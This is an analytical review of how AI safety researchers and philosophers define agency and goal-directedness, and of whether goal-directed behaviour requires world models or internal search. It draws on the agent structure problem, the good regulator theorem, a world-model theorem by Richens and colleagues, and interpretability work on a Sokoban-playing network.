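Richard Ngo uses "agency" and "goal-directedness" interchangeably, and his criteria for goal-directed agency include planning. He does not assume that an AI system with human-level general intelligence would be goal-directed, so he also leaves open whether it would be an agent. Under Russell and Norvig's definition, by contrast, any such system that reads messages and answers them is an agent.

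Ngo also suggests that a group could be more agentic than any of its members. For example, a company might enter new markets and outlast its competitors even though each employee carries out only one small routine. If agency and goal-directedness are the same, then a company that is more goal-directed than its employees is also more of an agent than they are. Someone who accepts that the company is more goal-directed but objects to calling it more of an agent, perhaps because a company can act only through people, is using two concepts.

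Dennett supports half of the claim that agency and goal-directedness are the same. He argues that we cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards ourselves and other intelligent beings, which implies that intelligent agents have goals, at least in his sense. But he also takes this stance towards thermostats without concluding that they are intelligent agents.

### Goal-directedness as one ingredient of agency

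People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses them as an example of intelligence without any power to act on the world. This is an idealization, since many patients can communicate with their eyes. Such a person may want a drink of water as much as anyone else. If wanting something is enough for goal-directedness, the person is goal-directed but has almost no agency, so the two concepts are not the same.

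Bengio and his co-authors divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree.

- Affordances are the actions available to a system and its freedom to choose among them. Internet access gives an AI system many more of them.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another when everything else is equal.
- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge, remember it and reason with it.

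A system is agentic if it can make choices in all three respects. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A language model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, but further training to follow instructions and please human raters typically makes it so.

Their example of a classifier shows how little a preference may involve. Suppose that 40% of scans with a certain appearance show a tumour. A classifier trained in the usual way, by maximizing the log likelihood of the correct labels, does best if it reports the true frequency, p = 0.4. If its designers give tumours twice the weight in training, its best report becomes

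2p / (1 + p) = 0.8 / 1.4 ≈ 0.57.

Bengio and colleagues say that the weighted classifier has a preference and the ordinary one doesn't, because the data determine the ordinary classifier's answer, while the extra weight is an arbitrary choice. But this preference doesn't fit their definition well, because the weighted classifier leans towards an answer without doing anything to favour a world with more tumours.

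If agency requires all three pillars (affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence), every agent is goal-directed, but some goal-directed systems are not agents. Even so, a system can have more agency than another while being less goal-directed. Bengio and colleagues give no formula for combining the pillars, but they argue that removing any one of them would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI system, which suggests multiplying the scores rather than averaging them. If the scores are multiplied, a system that scores 1 for affordances, 0.3 for goal-directedness and 1 for intelligence has an agency of 0.3. Another that scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5 has an agency of 0.225, although it is three times as goal-directed.

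The proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to be intelligent without being goal-directed. It would estimate the probability of an answer given the data, and only one estimate would be correct, so preferences would play no part in choosing it. Its proposers acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what someone with a certain goal would do next and then carrying out the answers. The goal would then come from the user, and the agent would be the whole arrangement rather than the AI alone.

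*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) combines goal-directedness with different ingredients. Foster's agents also persist over time, decide for themselves when to act, work in open environments that nobody has fully described to them, and work out a course of action after receiving a goal. He contrasts them with programs that keep clusters of computers in a specified state, which may run for months and correct every deviation unprompted, but only with corrections a developer wrote in advance. A chess program fails Foster's requirement of an open environment, whereas Bengio and colleagues' definition allows it a small degree of agency. Both definitions make agents a subset of goal-directed systems, but not the same subset.

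### Agents as systems with norms of their own

Biologically minded philosophers also require more than a goal, but their added requirements concern how the system exists and where its goal comes from. *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, sets out the three conditions that Abel and colleagues drew on, and requires the system to meet them by its own activity.

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, as a cell does by building its membrane.
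- Interactional asymmetry: the system actively and repeatedly changes how it interacts with its environment.
- Normativity: these changes can succeed or fail by some norm that the system itself generates.

On this account, an agent is a self-maintaining organization that helps to sustain itself by regulating its exchanges with its environment. Very simple precursors of cells could qualify, and so could something that isn't alive.

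Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a person with an involuntary tremor is not acting, because it is hard to say what the tremor could succeed or fail at. Its being involuntary can't be the whole explanation, since shivering is also involuntary but is subject to a norm, in that it warms the body and can fail to warm it enough. The tremor has no goal on most definitions, so it is a poor test of whether agency is narrower than goal-directedness.

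A better test is their refusal to count a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, for example by optimizing an externally fixed function. Many systems that pursue a goal by other definitions fail this requirement, including any machine whose designer chose what it should maximize. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, similarly distinguishes agency from physics, writing that among agents norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. On this view, the equilibrium a ball reaches at the bottom of a valley is not a goal.

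Fulda states in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* that agents are a class of goal-directed systems. By Fulda's definition, a system is goal-directed if it can reach an end despite disturbances and by different routes. A cheetah chasing a gazelle would turn left if the gazelle jumped left, and a guided missile would follow its target in the same way. Fulda calls only the cheetah an agent, because the missile's goal comes from its design and the cheetah's is intrinsic.

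Intrinsic goals are not always easy to recognize. Fulda cites protein folding, in which a molecule settles into energetically favourable shapes, as a sign of agency in cells. The molecule moves to lower energy much as a ball rolls into a valley. If the two cases differ, it must be because the cell needs the folded protein, and then the goal belongs to the cell.

### Direction from outside and control from inside

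Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, also hold that agents are a subset of goal-directed systems, but they have an unusual account of goal-directedness, in which a larger physical structure, or "field", guides a smaller thing inside it. For example, a dung beetle uses polarized light in the sky to roll its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line. When researchers blocked beetles' upward view with small shields, the beetles could no longer find their way. The beetle needs its brain to do this, but the information about which way to go comes only from the sky.

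Babcock and McShea count a rock falling down a well as goal-directed, though only minimally, because gravity guides it to the bottom. It is barely an agent, if at all, because nothing inside it guides anything else inside it. In their account, agency requires that the guiding field and the thing it guides both lie within the system. They compare a swimmer whom a current drags out to sea with one who swims out to escape noisy children. Both move steadily away from the shore, but the second does so because a state of the swimmer's own brain guides the parts that control the muscles. More layers of such internal guidance generally mean more agency. Even a hurricane has a little, since its rotation as a whole shapes its eye.

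Babcock and McShea conclude that the bacterium *E. coli* has more agency without a food gradient than in one, because nothing outside it is then influencing its course. *E. coli* alternates between swimming straight and tumbling into a random new direction. In a gradient, it swims straight for longer while the concentration is rising. If it moves at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds up the gradient and 1 second down, it gains 10 micrometres for each pair of runs. Without a gradient, it makes no progress in any particular direction. Babcock and McShea accept that it will then starve, and argue that organisms do best by giving up some agency.

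The wandering bacterium is a possible counterexample to Babcock and McShea's claim that agents are a subset of goal-directed systems, because the bacterium as a whole is no longer heading anywhere. They reply that the goal-directedness that matters for agency is inside the organism, where larger structures still direct smaller ones. Agents are therefore a subset of goal-directed systems only if a system counts as goal-directed when parts of it are. Flint's claim about agents and optimizing systems had a similar problem, because it compared a robot with a whole valley.

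### Adjusting to what has not yet happened

*A Matter of Time* describes goal-directed systems as those that keep themselves viable, and agents as those that also adjust to what has not yet happened. Merely settling into an equilibrium counts as neither goal-directedness nor agency, which excludes Babcock and McShea's rock. The system must itself produce and maintain the internal structure that makes the adjustments.

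The paper proposes a two-part test. Researchers would first predict a system's future viability from its surroundings and reactions, then measure how much adding certain internal variables reduces the average prediction error. Next, they would disrupt those variables and measure how much worse the system becomes at acting in ways that keep it viable, allowing for any general damage. The disruption is needed because a variable might predict the future without influencing it. The prediction step is meant to exclude ordinary feedback, which might influence behaviour without reflecting the future. One candidate for the test is the slime mould *Physarum*, a single cell without a nervous system, whose internal calcium oscillations may coordinate its movements. The paper reports no measurements.

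*A Matter of Time* calls its ordering of these conditions "defeasible", meaning that not every system has to follow it. The paper allows that machines, and organisms that depend on a host, can meet some of the conditions without the others. Synthetic vesicles that grow and multiply, for example, can reproduce without anticipating anything. So the claim that agency falls within goal-directedness is about one biological route to agency, and anticipation could exist in a system that does not maintain itself.

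### A chess engine and a bacterium

A chess engine examines positions that have not arisen and chooses its move accordingly, so it looks further ahead than any bacterium. It fails the definition in *A Matter of Time* only because its programmers supplied the board, the moves and the standard of success. It fails Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for the same reason, and also because it does nothing to produce its own boundary. Both accounts therefore exclude the engine for reasons other than anticipation, which is supposed to separate agents from merely goal-directed systems.

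*E. coli* meets all three of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions. It builds the membrane that separates it from the water, it drives its own flagella (the filaments that propel it), and its swimming can fail, in that the cell can starve. It is less certain whether the cell anticipates. It swims towards food before it runs out of energy, but it could do this simply by reacting to rising food concentrations, without representing any future state.

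Someone who follows Bengio and colleagues would probably say that the engine has a more obvious goal and far better reasoning than the bacterium, but that both can do very little. On the narrow views, only the bacterium is an agent, and the engine is a tool.

### Whether the source of a norm makes a difference

One objection is that a norm's origin makes no difference to what a system does. Suppose engineers assemble an exact copy of a living *E. coli*, and it swims up the same gradients as the original. If a designer's involvement were enough to make a goal derivative, the original would be an agent and the copy wouldn't, even though no experiment could tell them apart.

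This is a serious problem for Fulda's contrast between goals set by design and intrinsic goals, if that contrast concerns a system's history. It does not affect Barandiaran and colleagues' definition in the same way, because their definition depends on what the system's organization does now, and the copy maintains itself as well as the original does.

Researchers can also observe self-maintenance. A bacterium that loses its flagella grows new ones, while a chess engine with a corrupted scoring rule plays badly until someone repairs it. *A Matter of Time* proposes experiments in which researchers interrupt something a system depends on and see whether the system restores it. It also proposes a Semantic Closure Index, which measures the share of the parts connecting signals to useful responses that the system produces or maintains itself. Each part is weighted by its importance. A bacterium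 should score close to 1 because it builds its own receptors, and an ordinary chess engine should score close to 0.

However, these experiments show whether a system maintains itself, not how it pursues a goal. Two identical chess engines play the same moves even if one pays for its electricity with its prize money and the other's owner pays for it. An organism's own norm of staying alive can even be a worse guide to its behaviour than a simpler goal. *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. An observer would predict this by assuming that it seeks whatever its receptors respond to, but not by assuming that it seeks what keeps it alive.

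Under the norm of survival, the second observer can call the swim a mistake. This gives biologists a reason to care about a norm's source, since they want to explain what organs and behaviours are for. The objection is correct about predicting where a guided missile will go, because it doesn't matter to the prediction whose goal the missile has.

### What follows for optimization

The four views also differ on whether agents are optimizers. The table uses Hubinger and colleagues' definition, by which an optimizer searches internally, to show whether each view allows agents that aren't optimizers and optimizers that aren't agents.

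| What makes a system an agent | An agent that does not search | A searching system that is not an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving and acting | A reflex vacuum cleaner | The program for √2, unless a calculator counts as an agent |
| Goal-directedness by Ngo's criteria | None | The program for √2 |
| Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence | A network that proposes a chess move at once | The program for √2 |
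| Norms that the system itself generates | A bacterium | A chess engine |

Only the identity view makes every agent an optimizer. On that view, agency involves search if it requires planning and consequentialism. Bengio and colleagues describe planning, reasoning and learning as optimization problems, but they also allow a policy to plan implicitly, as a network does when it has learned to play good moves without comparing possible sequences of moves.

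Flint claims that every goal-directed agent forms an optimizing system. The novice chess player is an agent on all four views but loses, so winning can't be the target. But if an agent's basic norm is to keep itself going, as Barandiaran and colleagues hold, the target can be its own survival. The novice eats when hungry and shivers when cold, and so returns to a viable state from many disturbances, though not all. Agents in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense therefore form optimizing systems. This does little to support Flint's claim, because his example of a goal-directed agent is a robot built to move a ball, which they wouldn't count as an agent.

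In Babcock and McShea's account, more agency need not mean more optimization, because a bacterium gains agency when it leaves a food gradient, just as it stops moving towards food.

### Verdicts on the six systems

Each column applies one account of agency. The verdicts are applications unless the table marks them as the source's own.

| System | Perceives and acts | Three pillars | Norms of its own | Internal control | Anticipation |
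|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | No | No | No | Negligible (own verdict, on a falling rock) | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Barely | No | Slight | No (own verdict) |
| Growing tree | Yes, if growing counts as acting | Slight | Yes | Probably (own verdict, on sunflowers) | Probably |
| Program for √2 | Only as a calculator does | No | No (own verdict, on optimizing an externally fixed function) | Unclear | No |
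| Novice chess player | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, to a high degree (own verdict, on humans) | Yes |
| Trained policy that no longer learns | Yes, if it observes and acts | Depends on the policy | No, if its designers chose the goal | Unclear | No, if others built and maintain it |

If agency is the same as goal-directedness, then Ngo's criteria for goal-directedness are also criteria for agency, and only the novice clearly meets them.

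The tree fits the biological accounts well. It builds and repairs itself, and some species prepare for cold before it arrives by shedding their leaves as the days shorten. Whether this is anticipation depends on whether the response to shorter days counts as an internal structure concerned with the future or only as a reaction to light.

Babcock and McShea say that one thing controls another if changes in the first reliably show up in the second. A thermostat's sensor controls its switch in this sense, which gives the thermostat a trace of agency, although the sensor does not contain the switch. Their account is hard to apply to software because their fields are physical structures, and a program's routines are not physically inside one another.

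## Whether goal-directed behaviour requires a world model or internal search

A reflex vacuum cleaner, a bacterium and a network that immediately proposes a chess move each count as an agent on at least one view of agency, although none has to search. But each does only one kind of thing. A system that could pursue many goals in many environments might have to predict where its actions will lead and choose between them. If so, behavioural and structural definitions of agency would pick out nearly the same systems, at least among the more capable ones.

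Dovetail holds that successful agents are optimizers. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair suggests something close to the converse. He thinks an optimizing process that succeeds in a wide range of worlds would have to be more like an agent, because it would need to work out which world it is in and act accordingly. He lists this claim as something he would like to prove. If both claims were true, "successful agent" and "broadly successful optimizer" would mean almost the same thing, which could restore part of a hierarchy.

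### The agent structure problem

Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* describes a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a short post about it in 2019. It became better known when John Wentworth offered a bounty for progress on it in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (johnswentworth, 2022). Wentworth wants to show that a system that steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process.

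In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair gives a working hypothesis about what agent-like structure consists of.

- A world model starts out uncertain about which world the system is in and improves as observations arrive.
- A planning module proposes actions and uses the world model to predict their outcomes.
- A representation of values determines which of those outcomes the system prefers.

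A courier who checks the traffic, compares routes and takes the fastest has all three. Altair wants the structure to cover much more than perfect utility maximizers. Dovetail's *Ideal agent* points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes utility maximization only as behaviour, whereas Dovetail uses "utility maximizer" for an algorithm that maximizes utility by construction.

One of Wentworth's readers explained why the conjecture might be true. To control a distant part of the world, a system has to offset everything else that affects that part, often in advance, which requires prediction. The system will also meet new disturbances, so it needs a general way to turn its predictions into solutions. An ordinary thermostat needs neither ability, but one that could keep a room at the set temperature while a hostile human civilization tried to cool it would probably need both.

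Other readers looked for counterexamples, such as a black hole, which pulls in distant matter without modelling anything, and a virus, which can make a whole population cough. Flint imagined programming his computer to wait 24 hours and then take over many others through a flaw in their operating system. The computer would have no world model. But its attack would work only until someone fixed the flaw, whereas an agent would look for another one. Wentworth said he had always meant to require this kind of robustness and had forgotten to write it down. Requiring robustness does not exclude the black hole, since hardly anything can stop one, but a further condition might. One reader suggested requiring that the system's actions depend on its starting situation.

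Another reader replied to Flint that almost no initial state of a computer includes such an attack, so the programmer, who does have a world model, should be counted as part of the system. Flint answered that almost no arrangement of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen atoms includes a programmer either. The attack is also much simpler than a person, so it is more likely to arise by chance. Flint's answer is convincing, because a system's improbability doesn't determine whether we should include whatever produced it. Robustness is a better test because it depends on what the system itself can do.

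### Lookup tables

The standard counterexample to the conjecture is a lookup table like the stored maze routes. For any system that behaves like an agent, one can imagine a table that lists every possible sequence of observations and the system's next action after each. A program that reads its actions from this table behaves identically, but it has no planning module and no representation of values.

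One reply is that an agent may have had to work out the table's entries. The conjecture then holds for the table together with its history, just as a thermostat counts as an agent if its designers are included, but the table by itself is still a counterexample.

Altair's reply is to limit the length of a system's description. Suppose that each observation is a single bit. There are 2ᵗ possible sequences of t observations, so the table needs more than a billion rows for the step after 30 observations. For the step after 300, it needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A program that plans does not have to grow in this way. Altair therefore considers the set

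POL(t, r, n) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n}.

Here perf(π, t) is how well the policy π has done by time t across a class of environments, and len(π) is the length of its description. The set contains the policies whose performance is at least r and whose descriptions are no longer than n. Altair supposes that a function, struct, measures agent structure from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. He hopes for a theorem that puts a lower bound on struct for every policy in the set, with the bound approaching 1 as policies run longer and come closer to ideal performance.

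The environments must also be varied. If they are all mazes without loops, a short program can always reach the exit by following the left wall, but it is not much like an agent. Variety is also another way to exclude tables, because any finite table will fail in a large enough class of environments, where some observations have no row in the table.

Altair says that the idea is not yet even a conjecture, because he has not defined most of the quantities in it. The limit on length also raises a problem for systems that are neither tables nor planners. Ruoss and colleagues' largest chess network is vastly shorter than a table of all chess positions but much longer than a simple program that searches. If the limit is loose enough to admit the network, it admits a strong player that nobody has shown to search. If the limit is tighter, the theorem would not apply to the kind of system that people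 train.

According to Dovetail, a proof that systems need agent structure to do reliably well in many environments would let people infer a minimum level of agency from a system's performance. A disproof would mean that systems can succeed in this way without agent structure, and Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous. That expectation needs its own argument, because a virus can do great harm without planning.

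### Models and plans that cannot be separated

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Flint mainly objects that modelling and planning need not be separate parts. Flint compares two agents. The first improves both its model and its plan by small steps, as gradient descent does. The second starts with any plan and repeatedly samples some possible world models. It scores each model by its fit to the evidence, then adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one, adjusting more for models that fit better. The second agent should arrive at the same plan as the first, though usually after more computation, and it never stores an overall picture of the world.

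For example, suppose a robot has to wait for a visitor somewhere along a corridor. The evidence gives a 25% chance that the visitor will arrive at 0 metres and a 75% chance of 10 metres, and the robot wants to minimize the average squared distance. An agent with separate parts would calculate these probabilities, store them and then find the best position, 7.5 metres. Flint's agent would move its planned position x in proportion to

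0.25 × (0 − x) + 0.75 × (10 − x) = 7.5 − x,

and so also settle at 7.5 metres. It would work out the weights afresh at each step and discard them, so someone who inspected its memory between steps would find only a position.

This shows that no theorem can prove that every successful agent contains a world model and a planner as separate parts. It does not show that an agent can do without information about the world, since Flint's agent has to consult the evidence at every step. Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version of such an agent has to separate the world model from the planner.

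He also gave an example in which the separation only makes the process faster. A computer sends out simple robots each day to collect a resource, then builds the next day's robots to resemble the most successful ones. It is hard to say where this process has a world model or a plan. If the computer then trains a predictor on video of the robots and searches for designs that the predictor rates highly, it clearly has a world model and uses search. But the original process pursued the same objective, more slowly.

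An agent-like internal structure does not guarantee goal-directed behaviour either. Flint notes that a very general modelling and planning program connected to real sensors and motors would do nothing interesting, because it would be too slow. A system can therefore have all three of Altair's parts without steering anything towards a goal.

People also have trouble recognizing agent structure in systems whose parts they can study. On AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth discusses *E. coli*. Researchers model its workings as simple dynamical systems with occasional feedback loops, but they have no way to derive the goals and world models they talk about from these low-level dynamics.

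### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that seems to establish half of what Wentworth and Altair want to prove. Their paper was titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that responds to a changing system to keep some outcome steady.

Richens and colleagues explain in *General agents contain world models* that Conant and Ashby's theorem shows much less than its title claims. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which always gives the same response to the same state. Conant and Ashby call this policy a model because it assigns a response to each state, but it may assign the same response to every state. For example, a blind that stays shut regulates the light in a room perfectly, because it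 keeps the room equally dark in any weather. The blind counts as a model of the weather by the theorem's standard, even though its position gives no information about the weather.

Wentworth later proposed a repaired version, the Gooder Regulator theorem. In this version, the regulator faces one of many possible tasks, most of which the shut blind would fail, and it has to store what it has observed before it learns which task it faces. For example, someone might look out of the window in the morning and write a note about the weather without knowing whether they will later need to choose a coat, water the garden or hang out washing. They would have to record everything about the weather that could affect any of these.

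One of Wentworth's readers asked why this theorem doesn't solve the agent structure problem. The likely reason is that it describes the information a good regulator has to keep, but doesn't show whether the regulator uses that information to search for actions. The theorem brings behavioural and structural definitions closer only where a structural definition requires a model of the current state.

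### What an agent with many goals must know

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from continual perception and action without any internal representation of the world. Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently general agent must have such a representation.

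The environments considered have a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. The probability P_ss′(a) that action a leads from state s to state s′ does not change over time. A world model is an approximation of these probabilities with a limited error.

The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. One can put goals in sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth. One can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine through a fixed series of actions or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. An agent with failure rate δ and maximum goal depth n satisfies

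P(π achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × max over π′ of P(π′ achieves ψ)

for every such goal ψ of depth n or less. If the best possible robot would either repair the machine or alert the engineer 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 has to manage at least 72%. The definition does not mention how the agent works or require it to have consistent preferences.

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of any such agent determines a world model if n is greater than 1. They prove this with a procedure that extracts the model from the agent's choices, in effect by offering the agent bets on the outcomes of its own actions.

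Suppose a robot's wheels slip on a wet floor, so the command "forward" moves it with probability p = 0.75. An observer who doesn't know p asks the robot to light a red or a green lamp and then try "forward" ten times from the same spot. The robot meets its goal if it lights the red lamp and moves at most k times, or lights the green lamp and moves more than k times. It can't influence how many times it moves, so it does best to light the lamp that matches the more probable result.

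| k | Chance of moving at most k times | Chance of moving more than k times | Better lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.78 | Green |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.53 | Green |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | Red |

As the observer raises k, an optimal robot switches from green to red at k = 8. The observer then estimates p as (8 − ½)/10 = 0.75, which happens to be exactly right. A robot with δ = 0.2 might switch at 7, because 0.47 is more than 80% of 0.53, giving an estimate of 0.65. By repeating this for every state, action and result, the observer recovers all the transition probabilities without looking inside the robot.

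The general error bound is

|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Ten attempts correspond to a goal depth of 21, so with δ = 0.2 the error in the example is at most 0.15 if we use the slightly simpler estimate k/10. Long goals can make up for poor performance. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 2,001 still reveals p to within about 0.04. But an agent need not know much about rare events, even if it is optimal. If p is 0.001, an optimal agent for goals of depth 21 can be wrong by 0.01, ten times the true value.

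The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal, so it doesn't answer Levine's objection that one cannot recover both a goal and a world model from behaviour. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, and existing methods infer a goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues add the remaining case, inferring a model from a policy and a goal.

### Testing the extraction

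Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of experience, ranging from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The following table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of these amounts and three of the goal depths they used.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
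|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Greater depth helped at first but made little difference beyond 50, probably because the procedure cannot recover more than the agent has learned. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so an agent with 500 steps of experience has tried each one only five times on average, which is too few to learn accurate probabilities.

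Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging, since no real system does well at every goal up to a given depth.

The agents in these experiments already had explicit world models, which they had learned from experience and used for planning. The procedure had access only to their choices, so the results show that it can recover a model from behaviour, but not that a network without an explicit model learns one through training. Only the theorem supports that claim, and only for networks that satisfy its assumptions.

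### Short-sighted agents and changing environments

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only goals they can reach at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Suppose two buttons are equally likely to open a door. Pressing either one is optimal whether they work 1% or 99% of the time, so the agent's choice does not depend on knowing how often they work. A thermostat responds only to the current temperature, so it is also short-sighted, and the theorem gives no reason to think it has a world model.

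The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment. People and robots usually see only part of theirs, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would then have to learn about the hidden parts. A chess engine sees the whole board, but the theorem does not cover an engine whose only goal is winning, because nobody can ask it to pursue the other goals the theorem requires.

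Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. An agent can pursue many goals in one environment without such a model. For example, a robot in a greenhouse may only need to know that the thermometer's reading rises and falls with the temperature. If someone might warm the thermometer with their hand, the robot also has to know that the temperature affects the reading and not the reverse. Kenton and colleagues' definition of agency requires agents to adapt to new environments, but those that adapt to only one or two changes, such as the mouse on the ice, may not need a full causal model.

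### A world model without a search

A lookup table can satisfy the theorem's definition of an agent. If it lists an optimal action for every goal and every history, the observer can query it about the lamps and recover the same probabilities as from a robot that plans. The theorem shows that a table good enough for many long goals encodes the transition probabilities in its entries.

In this sense, having a world model is close to a behavioural property, because it depends only on the policy. This helps an observer who has no access to the system's internals, and it means that Flint's example of entangled modelling and planning does not undermine the theorem. But for the same reason, the theorem cannot establish any particular internal arrangement. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan.

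A chess player, for example, might know exactly what every move does and still choose from habit. The theorem shows that wide-ranging goal-directed behaviour requires the knowledge that a search could use, which brings behavioural and structural definitions closer together. To find out whether a system carries out the search, researchers have to examine its internal process directly.

### Planning inside a Sokoban player

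In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network that plays levels with four boxes on an 8-by-8 board. The network was trained with model-free reinforcement learning, so it had no explicit world model, and nobody programmed it to search. Its memory has three layers, each laid out like the board with 32 numbers per square, and it does three rounds of computation before each move.

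They count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. To look for plans, they asked two questions about each square:

- From which direction, if any, will the player next step onto it?
- In which direction, if any, will the player next push a box off it?

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, with only 160 weights each, to predict the answers from the 32 numbers in the network's memory for that square. They trained the classifiers on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The classifiers did far better than ones that saw only the board. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares made little difference, so the network appears to store its plan for each square at the corresponding place in its memory.

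This alone would not show planning, since a network that acted from habit might also have internal signs of its future moves. Bush and colleagues therefore examined how the predicted paths developed. In one puzzle, the network first formed a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the short route was impossible. In others, it extended several paths at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Bush and colleagues found this strongly similar to bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem and can greatly reduce the number of paths to consider. With three options at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 paths from one end, but only 243 from each end to the middle.

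The researchers also edited the plan represented in the network's memory, and could make the network form and carry out a plan they had chosen. This is the best evidence that the network uses the paths it represents, because changing a by-product would not change what it does. The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker, since it comes from examining examples.

Extra computation also helps the network, as one would expect if it were searching. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a network of this design solves 4.7% more levels if it processes the first position ten times before moving. The gain is small and by itself could have another explanation, but Bush and colleagues found that the ability to benefit from extra computation appeared during training at the same time as the internal plans.

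The network probably meets the search part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since it considers paths, rejects some and acts on others. It is less clear whether the network explicitly represents an objective. The targets are visible on the board, and a process that connects boxes to targets might never score a whole plan. Someone who requires a stored objective could therefore still deny that the network is an optimizer.

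The Sokoban network is also an example of a trained policy that can search after it has stopped learning, but this does not show that every strong player has to search. The network can revise its plan over several rounds of computation, and the layout of its memory suits a game played on squares. Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks play strongly even though they process each position only once. Both results are consistent with the view that search is one of several ways for a network to produce goal-directed behaviour.
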